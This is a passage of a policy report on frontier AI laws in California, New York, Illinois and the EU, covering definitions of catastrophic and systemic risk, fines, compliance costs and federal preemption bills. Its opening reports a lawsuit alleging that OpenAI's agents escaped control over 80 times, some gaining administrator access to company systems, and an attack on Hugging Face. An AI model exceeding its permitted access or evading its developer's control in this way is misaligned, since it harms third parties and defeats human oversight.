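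The Hugging Face attack led to a much larger case. Attorneys general from 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI in August, Bonta served a subpoena in September, and California sued on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. According to TheWrap, the complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times and that some gained administrator access to the company's own systems.

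OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. It cites the technical and independent reports it has published and its stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic.

The suit relies on two older parts of state law, public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law. None of the press accounts mentions a claim under SB 53, and the facts fit that act poorly. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, but only if the harm could reach the act's threshold for deaths, injuries or damage. Nobody has reported injuries at Hugging Face. The attorney general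 could still argue that OpenAI broke its published framework or misled the public about catastrophic risk.

The older law may also be the more expensive one. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation, along with court orders for monitoring and secure testing. He is also asking for the profits from the practices he calls risky. The penalties would total $200,000 if a court counted one violation for each of the 80 alleged incidents, or $2.5 billion if OpenAI had misled a million Californians about safety and the court counted one violation for each of them. Nobody knows yet which method the court would use.

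A separate case could weaken SB 53. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, is challenging another Californian law, which requires developers to disclose summaries of their training data. It argues that this violates its right to free speech. A lower court refused to suspend the law, and SpaceXAI has appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad ruling for the company could put the disclosure duties in the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws at risk. A narrow ruling, for example that the training-data law is too vague, would do them much less harm.

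### What the Carnegie report recommends for SB 53

*Trust but Verify*, which Scott Singer and colleagues published through the Carnegie Endowment on 10 November 2026, is a guide to implementing SB 53. It describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Singer was also a lead author of the 2025 report to Governor Newsom that first outlined this approach.

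According to the report, the most important early choices are which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The report also says California still needs more people who can evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research.

So far, SB 53 has relied more on trusting developers than on verifying their safety practices. The first serious check on a Californian developer's safety practices came from a subpoena in a case that apparently rests on other laws. According to the report's summary, SB 53 should not be the last word.

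Several contributors have since taken jobs with the parties concerned. Michael Chen is now at the Office of Emergency Services, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, is at OpenAI. The report states that they finished their work on it before taking these jobs. The moves reflect the small number of people who know this subject more than they reflect bias, but they will make it harder for California to find experts without ties to the companies.

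### Whether the fines could deter

Calder earned $700 million in 2026, or about $80,000 an hour. Christoph calculates that 3% of Alphabet's worldwide turnover would exceed €9 billion, so its turnover is more than €300 billion a year, or over €34 million an hour.

| Maximum fine | Calder | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| California, or a first violation in New York: $1 million | 0.14% of revenue, or 12.5 hours of sales | Less than 2 minutes of sales |
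| Later violation in New York: $3 million | 0.43% of revenue, or about a day and a half | About 5 minutes |
| EU: 3% of turnover | $21 million, or 11 days | Over €9 billion, or 11 days |

Deterrence also depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose Calder could release a new model a week earlier by skipping a test that its framework requires, and the model will bring in a fifth of the company's revenue, or about $2.7 million a week. If the chance of a maximum fine is one in four, the expected fine is $250,000 in California and $5.25 million in the EU. On money alone, Calder would skip the test in California but run it in the EU.

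This makes the state penalties look weaker than they are. SB 53 sets its maximum per violation, so a developer that skipped a test, hid that in its release report and then denied it could face three penalties. A case also exposes internal documents, which customers and investors read. But even a hundred maximum penalties would barely affect a company the size of Alphabet, since $100 million is less than three hours of its sales.

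The EU figure is a maximum, and the Commission must make the fine proportionate. It has also been slow to impose fines under similar laws. According to Christoph, it opened cases against X and other platforms within months of gaining powers under the Digital Services Act, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Political pressure may slow it further, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

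The power to restrict a model probably deters developers more than any of the fines. If a fifth of Calder's sales came from the EU, losing that market for three months would cost it $35 million, well above its maximum fine. The losses would begin at once, whereas Calder could fight a fine in court for years. The California and New York frontier laws give officials no such power, although Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

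## Which rights and harms the rules protect

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois wrote their frontier laws to prevent mass casualties and very large losses, so California's law fits the attack on Hugging Face poorly. The EU's duties for the most powerful models also cover rights such as privacy and equal treatment, but developers have much more freedom in how they deal with those risks than in how they deal with risks from weapons.

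### Catastrophic risk in the American state laws

The State of California defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model "will materially contribute to" one of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

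- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the Illinois definition nearly identical to those of California and New York. Under the New York State Senate text, a fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

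The definition has narrowed over time. According to CSIS, the vetoed SB 1047 covered damage of $500 million or more and had a general category for grave harm to public safety and security. SB 53 dropped that category but was the first of these bills to include loss of control. Legislators also lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 before passing it.

A harm has to meet every part of the definition, so some very large harms are not covered. If a model defrauds a million people of $2,000 each, the loss is $2 billion, but the developer can argue that each fraud was a separate incident. An attack on a power grid also seems to fall outside the list if a criminal directs the model through it step by step, however many people die, because a person was in control throughout.

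The laws also exclude risks posed by information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This protects a developer whose model repeats a textbook. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a model combines steps from forty published papers into a working procedure that is not itself public, and no court has decided the question.

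### Systemic risk in the EU

The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models.

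The definition has no casualty figure or list of causes. "Fundamental rights" are those in the EU's Charter, which include non-discrimination, the protection of personal data and intellectual property, so a harm that injures nobody can qualify. But the definition alone doesn't establish how many people must suffer discrimination before the risk is systemic.

Japan's 2024 draft law referred generally to the rights and interests of citizens. The November 2026 outlines concentrate on cyberattacks and weapons. If Parliament passes them, Japan's first binding duties will be closer to the American list than to the 2024 wording.

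### How the EU code ranks risks

The EU's code of practice has four compulsory risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Any other risk has to pass through a filter, which the safety chapter published by the European Commission sets out. Suppose Calder, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, is considering discrimination:

1. **Listing.** Calder lists risks that its model could pose and that might be systemic. It must draw on the code's examples, which include discrimination, loss of privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. It also takes account of past incidents and anything relevant that the AI Office has told it.
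2. **Analysis.** Calder examines the nature and sources of each risk. The code's list of sources includes "discriminatory bias", the number of users, and capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights.
3. **Decision.** Calder decides which of the risks meet the three conditions in the Act's definition, on capabilities, impact and scale.

Discrimination could easily meet the conditions on impact and scale if many banks and employers use the model. The condition on capabilities is harder to meet, because much smaller models are biased too. Calder could conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced models and drop it. If Calder keeps the risk, it has to assess it as fully as a risk involving weapons.

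The rules protect some rights without the filter, because harmful manipulation is a compulsory category and covers the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics such as race or religion.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

The chairs changed this ranking during the drafting. Early drafts counted infringements of fundamental rights among the core risks, according to *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Even then, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights organisation, complained that the first draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over existing harms to rights.

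In the third draft, of March 2025, the chairs moved discrimination from the compulsory list to the optional one, as Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reported. Rights groups including ARTICLE 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's charity 5Rights protested to the Commission in a joint letter, Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They feared that companies would choose which risks to investigate, and that outside evaluators would then examine only those. They also answered three arguments for the change:

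| Argument for the third draft | The rights groups' answer |
|---|---|
| Many companies already use similar safety frameworks, so compliance would be easy | Only one of the frameworks the chairs cited deals seriously with human rights and child sexual abuse material; Meta's and Google's leave out bias |
| Risks to rights arise more clearly in finished products, so the companies that make those should deal with them | They also come from how a developer trains a model, and the Act makes the developer assess systemic risks whatever duties other companies have |
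| A systemic risk must result from high-impact capabilities | Members of the European Parliament and the Spanish presidency, who had negotiated the Act, rejected this reading |

The groups are convincing about existing frameworks, since a code that copies companies' current practices cannot fill the gaps in them. The chairs had a better case on the legal question. The Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and negotiators cannot change the text by explaining later what they meant. But the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's preamble gives harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples. Those examples would make little sense if such risks could never qualify.

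The final code requires signatories to consider rights when they list possible risks, but the condition on capabilities remains. Several critics were satisfied. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomed the wider range of risks, and *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, from the human rights group WITNESS, praised a clearer approach to systemic risk. Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for the European Parliament, said legislators had secured important provisions on rights and copyright, but that model providers had also won concessions, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI Code of Practice*.

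The chairs did not concede the legal point and, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They had written the chapter assuming it would bind about 5 to 15 companies. If the Commission follows their reading, most developers will be able to drop discrimination at the last step of the filter.

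### Copyright

Developers have more concrete duties on copyright than on any other right, and these duties cover far more companies. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* notes that most of the draft code's commitments, by contrast, applied only to models with systemic risk.

Since 2019, EU law has let anyone copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them and the rights holder has not reserved that use. The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for respecting those reservations. The code contains five copyright measures, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). Signatories commit to keep a copyright policy up to date, not bypass paywalls when crawling the web, obey reservations, try to prevent their models from reproducing protected works, and provide a contact point for complaints.

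The public summary of training content is meant to show rights holders where to direct a complaint. Under the AI Office's template, a developer names the large public data sets it used and lists the top tenth of the web domains it scraped, by amount of content. Suppose a publisher has put its novels behind a paywall and reserved its rights. If it finds its own site in Calder's summary, it can ask Calder how the crawler got past the paywall, complain to the AI Office or sue for infringement in a national court.

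A publisher whose site is not listed learns much less. The site may have been too small for the top tenth, or the novels may have come from a pirated copy elsewhere. The summary does not list individual works, so it cannot show whether Calder used a particular book.

These duties have produced little so far. In August 2026 the Commission was still asking companies about missing summaries, and rights holders know least about those companies' models.

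### Personal data

Neither the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models nor the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois include a separate duty on personal data. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers it. A developer needs a legal basis for training on information about identifiable people, even if the information came from a public website. People can ask to see their data, have it corrected or erased, or object to its use. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, which exceeds the AI Act's 3% for general-purpose models.

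In March 2023, before the AI Act was passed, Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It restored the service about a month later, after adding a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. These data rights are harder to apply to a finished model. A developer can remove someone's data from the training set for its next model, but it cannot easily remove the data from existing weights, so it usually blocks outputs that contain it instead.

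A capable model might identify an anonymous writer by connecting small clues from hundreds of posts. That ability grows with the model's general capability, so it meets the EU code's condition on capabilities more easily than bias does. If the code covered this risk, Calder would have to test for it before release.

### A weapon, a loan and a library of books

| Harm | California, New York and Illinois | EU | Japan, under current law |
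|---|---|---|---|
| The model helps someone build a weapon | Covers the developer if the risk meets the casualty or damage figure | Covers the developer; assessment is compulsory | Guidance only |
| The model's bias affects millions of loan decisions | Leaves it to discrimination law | The developer must consider it but may drop it; other rules bind the product maker and the bank | Guidance; the government can examine the case |
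| The developer trained the model on copyrighted books | Leaves it to copyright law | The developer needs a copyright policy and a public summary; courts decide on infringement | Voluntary "comply or explain" code; copyright law |

The state laws and the EU code both require Calder to assess the risk that its model helps someone make a weapon, but their reporting duties can differ after an attack. Suppose someone uses the model's advice to release a toxic gas, and 30 people are seriously injured. Calder probably would not have to report this in the three states, because fewer than 50 people were hurt and nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model. Under the EU code, it would have to report the injuries. In both places, the victims would have to rely on ordinary liability law for compensation.

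Suppose banks use Calder's model to screen 4 million loan applications a year, and bias causes it to wrongly reject 3% of them, or 120,000. Even if each of those applicants lost $10,000, for a total of $1.2 billion, the state frontier laws would not apply. A refused loan is probably not property damage, the refusals are not a single incident, and the model did none of the things those laws list. American law against credit discrimination binds the lender, and New York's frontier act leaves such duties in place.

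In Europe, Calder must at least consider the risk and tell companies that build on its model about the model's limits. The AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use and places duties on both the maker of the scoring product and the bank. If the bias breaks EU rules that protect fundamental rights, the code also requires Calder to report a serious incident once it knows its model was involved. This appears to apply even if Calder had dropped discrimination from its assessment. South Korea likewise regulates the loan product regardless of the size of the model behind it.

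No state frontier law requires Calder to disclose its training data, though California's separate training-data law, which SpaceXAI is challenging, requires a summary. Authors in the United States rely on the federal courts. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, after a judge ruled that training on books could be fair use but keeping the pirated copies was not. Europe's disclosure duties have not directly paid authors anything, but the summaries they require can help authors find evidence before they sue. American authors often get such evidence only through litigation.

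### Narrow lists or broad ones

The American approach is measurable because its list of causes is short, so a developer knows what to test. Calder, for example, can have novices attempt a dangerous laboratory procedure with and without the model and measure the difference. The casualty figure is less precise than it looks, because no test can show whether a gain of 35 points would lead to 49 victims or 51.

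Narrow laws are also easier to pass, and each state that has enacted a frontier law used the narrow definition. Even the EU's short compulsory list drew complaints that it was too demanding. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face warned that the draft's compulsory risks would keep smaller companies and researchers from developing the technology.

The argument for a broad list is that people are far more likely to be refused a loan, scammed or shown in a faked intimate image than attacked with a biological weapon. A law that leaves out these more common harms would mainly protect people from events that have not happened yet. The rights groups quoted the first *International AI Safety Report*, which described scams, abusive images, bias and privacy violations as well-established harms of general-purpose AI.

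The main objection is that a developer does not control how customers use its model. The fairness of a bank's loan decisions depends on the bank's instructions to the model, its cut-off score and the people who apply. Calder sees none of these, so holding it responsible for every lender's results would be unreasonable.

However, Calder could detect some of the bias by testing the model itself. It could submit 10,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name and compare the scores. If the scores differ, the bias affects every lender that uses the model, and only Calder can retrain the model to remove it. The case for a duty on the developer is even stronger for child sexual abuse material, because the developer chooses the training images and decides which requests the model refuses.

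A workable rule could therefore cover harms that the developer can detect and correct in the model. Under that rule, Calder would have to run the paired applications but would not have to predict each bank's decisions. The EU code's test is instead whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models, so a developer can exclude a bias it could have measured because smaller models have it too.

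## What the rules cost, and how governments weigh innovation and competitiveness

Running 10,000 paired loan applications would cost Calder, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, almost nothing. Few opponents of frontier regulation object to a single test like that. They worry about the combined cost of all the duties, and about approval requirements delaying models while Chinese developers release theirs.

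### The competitiveness argument

In August 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, attacked a proposal for a federal body that would test and approve models before release. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a sympathetic profile from Freedom Bunker, quotes him calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He expected models to line up for tests, said that aviation and medicines regulators take years to approve products, and concluded that China would win.

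Sacks also thinks such rules would protect the biggest companies. Writing a safety framework takes a small company about as long as a large one, so the same duty uses up a larger share of the small company's budget. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he accuses Anthropic's chief executive of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it can easily meet, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source competitors.

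Another complaint concerns regulation by individual states. A commentary in Lawfare, a legal publication, points out that developers do not train a different model for each state, so a state that regulates training may change the product for the whole country. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal statute, would have combined transparency duties with a three-year national "learning period" to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

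In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Steven Koonin of the Hoover Institution doubts that regulating development can work well at all. He accepts that a country can regulate how people use AI within its borders, but argues that structural features of development at the global frontier weaken the traditional tools of regulation. On this view, a country that acts alone bears the burden of its rules and may still face dangerous models from abroad.

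### The reply from supporters

None of the frontier laws enacted so far in the United States (California, New York and Illinois) or the EU creates the queue that Sacks describes, because none makes developers wait for official approval before releasing a model. China comes closer, with its security assessments and algorithm filings for services offered to the public. American and European rules also bind Chinese developers when they offer models in those markets, but not when they offer them in China.

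Supporters add that the laws cover few companies and mostly require what those companies already do. Anthropic made this case when it endorsed SB 53, noting that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar frameworks while competing vigorously. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* takes OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for the Illinois bill as a sign that frontier companies do not expect compliance to be burdensome. A lobbying network linked to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the Illinois bill.

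These endorsements are ambiguous evidence, because Sacks's theory also predicts that large companies will support rules their rivals would struggle to meet. But that strategy works only if the rules burden those rivals. California's fuller duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue, and smaller developers of frontier models have to publish only seven basic facts at release. Regulatory capture is therefore a poor explanation of the state laws, though it could apply to a future law with lower thresholds.

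The last argument in the reply is that regulation helps adoption. Darrell West of Brookings, quoted in Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, argues that people take up new technology more slowly when they do not trust it. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, think only swift action by Congress can restore Americans' trust. The link between regulation and adoption is plausible, but nobody has shown that a law requiring safety frameworks makes people more willing to use a chatbot. The usage figures that Japan's study group collected do not settle the question, because Japan was far behind both China, which has strict rules, and the United States, which has few.

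### What the cost estimates measure

There appears to be no official estimate of what it costs a developer to comply with SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act dates from 2021, before legislators added the chapter on models. Most of the cost figures people cite measure something else.

The only cost analysis aimed at a frontier law is *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an unverified document generated with the chatbot Claude. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, discusses an official cost estimate for Californian rules on automated decisions. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites two cost figures for the EU's AI Act, one from Laurer and colleagues and one from Koh and colleagues.

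| Estimate | Who produced it | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year, then 1,200 to 1,600 a year | A chatbot, at a user's request | The RAISE Act, apparently before its amendment | Evidence from any company's records |
| $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year | Californian officials, quoted by AEI | Programmers' time under the rules on automated decisions | All frontier duties |
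| Up to 17% of the cost of an AI system | Laurer and colleagues, 2021 | The AI Act as first proposed | Duties on model developers, which came later |
| Up to €400,000 | Koh and colleagues, 2024 | Some types of AI system under the AI Act | A separate figure for frontier models |

The 17% figure is the most misleading of these when people apply it to frontier developers. It is an upper limit for a company that met none of the Act's requirements beforehand, expressed as a share of the cost of one high-risk product. For a $100 million training run it would give $17 million, an estimate nobody has made.

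The chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but it allows a rough calculation. At an assumed $300 an hour, 2,800 hours would cost $840,000. This is 0.8% of SB 1047's $100 million training-cost threshold and 0.12% of Calder's yearly revenue. If the true number of hours were ten times higher, the cost would still be about 8% of a $100 million training run.

Paperwork is only part of the cost. Evaluating a model for biological risk takes specialists and computing power, and securing its weights against a skilled criminal group may require rebuilding internal systems. Developers will also have to pay for an auditor in Illinois and for part of the regulator's budget in New York. How much the laws add to a company's costs depends on what it would do without them. If it already tests its models, publishing a summary adds little, but if it had planned to skip the tests, the laws add the full cost of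 testing.

### Delays and withheld products

A wait before release could cost far more than the paperwork. If Calder's new model brings in about $2.7 million a week, as in the earlier example, a four-week wait would cost it almost $11 million, 13 times the cost of the 2,800 hours of paperwork. Sacks is right that an approval system could be expensive. By the same arithmetic, disclosure laws appear cheap because they impose no wait.

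No published study appears to have measured how the frontier laws affect investment or release dates. Some examples critics give involve other laws. In 2024 Meta withheld models that process images from users in the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, but its dispute with regulators at the time was about training on Facebook and Instagram posts under data-protection law. Data-protection law also led to ChatGPT's absence from Italy in 2023.

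That law, the GDPR, also provides some of the best evidence that regulation can reduce innovation. Economists who tracked Google's app store found that about a third of apps left after the law took effect and that new launches fell by half. But the GDPR covers companies of every size, and most of those apps came from small developers. A law that covers a dozen large firms should affect far fewer newcomers.

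Investors have not obviously retreated from California. Anthropic raised $65 billion the week the Illinois House passed SB 315, five months after California's SB 53 took effect. Nobody knows how much it would have raised without these laws, so the amount rules out only a very large effect on investment.

The clearest interruption by a government so far came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic and the company's two most advanced models were unavailable for almost three weeks. No published criteria governed the decision. This supports the argument that clear legislation could make business more predictable, although that would depend on what the legislation allows officials to do.

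### Concessions for smaller developers

The thresholds are the main concession to small firms, but legislators have also used grace periods. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) gives 2 August 2027 as the EU compliance deadline for models on the market before 2 August 2025. Illinois postponed its framework and audit duties to 2028, and South Korea promised at least a year without fines. Japan passed a law that includes no fines.

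The EU's open-source exemption is more useful to researchers. It lifts the documentation duties but not the requirements for a copyright policy and a training-data summary. Qualifying providers based outside the EU also do not need a representative there.

Many downloadable models do not qualify for the exemption. The licence must let anyone use, change and share the model, and the Commission's Guidelines exclude licences that limit use to research or depend on the number of users. Meta's Llama licence does not qualify because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. A provider also loses the exemption if it charges for the model.

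The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so Calder would still have every systemic-risk duty if it gave its model away. This makes sense because a developer cannot recall published weights. California, New York and Illinois have no exemption for open-source models, but few such models are trained with more than 10^26 operations.

### The EU's Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission responded to businesses' calls to pause the AI Act by proposing the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It estimated that its simplification plans would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That total includes savings from data and cybersecurity rules as well as AI rules, without a separate figure for model developers.

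Negotiators agreed on the AI amendments in spring 2026. They postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. They did so partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late.

Model developers got much less. The Omnibus gave the AI Office more responsibility for supervising products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so a developer with its own chatbot deals with fewer national authorities. Companies with generative systems already on the market got a few extra months to mark the output as machine-made. But legislators did not change the duties on general-purpose models, the 10^25 FLOP presumption, the code of practice or the fines. So a bank that screens loans with Calder's model gained 16 months, but Calder got no extra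 time to meet its own duties.

Europe's concession, a 16-month delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules, mainly benefited companies that use AI, which far outnumber frontier developers and include many more European firms. During the delay, people refused a loan by a biased system cannot rely on those rules.

### Public computing

Governments can also help smaller developers directly. SB 53 created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, with a report due by 1 January 2027. The act did not fund the cluster, which depends on a later decision by the legislature. In February 2025, the EU announced a €20 billion fund for large AI computing centres.

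Such a cluster would be more useful to a university studying a frontier model than to a start-up trying to compete with one. At SB 1047's prices, 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, and a developer needs many experiments before its final training run.

### How the state bills shrank

California's SB 1047 was the strictest frontier AI bill to pass a US state legislature. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also placed duties on auditors and on cloud companies that rented out large computing clusters. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had already dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway in September 2024.

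According to CSIS, its most controversial provisions included a "kill switch" requirement that the developer be able to shut down a model and its derivatives. No later state bill in the CSIS comparison includes this requirement.

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, kept the safety framework. SB 1047 would have let a court ask whether the developer's precautions were reasonable, but under SB 53 the court asks whether the developer published its precautions and followed them.

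New York went through the same process in one year. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, included a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. It also had the $100 million spending test and the distillation clause, which Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) compares with SB 53's rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that legislators amend it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment narrowed the group of large developers by replacing the compute-based test with a revenue test. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) lists lower penalties and a new oversight office among the agreed changes.

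| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company or cost test | Over $100 million in compute for the model | Over $500 million revenue for fuller duties | $100 million in compute | Over $500 million revenue for fuller duties |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
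| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | Added in July, deleted in September | Deleted from an earlier version | No |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum first penalty fell from $10 million under California's SB 1047 to $1 million under SB 53. New York's maximum also fell tenfold, in under a year. But the amendment that cut New York's fines also strengthened supervision by giving the state an office that can write rules, which California lacks.

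Industry pressure was part of the reason for these changes. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reported in early 2026 that Leading the Future, a political group funded by technology investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, had spent more than $1 million against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's author, in his campaign for Congress. Bores proposed a federal law that would restore the independent testing in his original bill. Illinois then brought back audits with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, so not every change has weakened state laws.

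### The attempts to override state law

Opponents of state regulation first tried to stop it through the federal budget. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Senate rules keep most non-budget measures out of such bills, so senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. About 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, asked Congress to drop the moratorium.

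Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee co-sponsored the final compromise, a five-year version of the moratorium, and then opposed it (Center for American Progress, 2025). She feared that it would let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin was large partly because the clause covered children's safety, faked images and consumer protection as well as frontier models, and offered no federal rules in exchange.

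In December 2025, President Trump issued an order that set up a task force to sue states and told the Commerce Department to withhold some of its $42.5 billion in broadband funds from states with onerous AI laws. By June, this effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

The White House also lobbied states directly. Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill* reported in February 2026 that the White House was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill in Utah. The bill copied much of SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test, and added plans for protecting children. The opposition is hard to explain by compliance cost, since the largest developers already had to meet nearly the same duties in California. The March 2026 recommendations to Congress confirmed that the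 administration wanted to override both existing and future state laws.

State frontier laws conflict less than the word "patchwork" suggests. Their thresholds match, and one release document can satisfy all three. None of them regulates how developers train models, so the Lawfare commentary's concern about training rules does not yet apply. The remaining differences are in audits, deadlines and fees. But more states could pass laws, and a fourth might set its own testing method.

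### The FRONTIER Act

Supporters of preemption made more progress when they offered federal duties in return. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state laws for three years, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that this had already brought Trahan significant criticism. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* sets out the argument that one national standard supports innovation better than fragmented rules. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

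Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, counts three Republicans and three Democrats among the sponsors. It would apply to models above 10^26 operations, and Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

- **Every frontier developer** publishes a transparency report at release and reports critical safety incidents.
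- **A large developer** also writes and follows a safety framework, has a yearly audit and registers. This tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.
- **A very large developer** also retains a licensed verifier that continually assesses whether it has reduced its risks to an acceptable level. This tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period.

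A new official in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers and set minimum requirements for frameworks. The department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying a suspension order.

In return, states could not impose new duties on frontier transparency, audits or incident reporting. According to the summary, the clause targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois, though the word "new" makes it open to dispute whether statutes already in force are covered. States would keep their general laws, protections for children and rules on how people use AI.

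The result for Calder depends on how much it has spent on AI development in three years. If it has spent $1.2 billion, it is a large developer and faces stricter supervision than in California. The maximum fine for missing a duty for 30 days would be $30 million instead of $1 million. If it has spent $900 million, it falls into the lowest tier, and preemption could free it from the framework that California now requires.

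The bill would also require Calder to report the theft in September, not only the hospital attack in November, because its definition of a critical safety incident includes theft of model weights without requiring an injury.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal instead proposed compulsory testing by the Energy Department before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Of the Senate proposals, this comes closest to the queue that Sacks fears. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* mentions another draft, by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and the White House Accord remained voluntary.

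### Anthropic's draft bill

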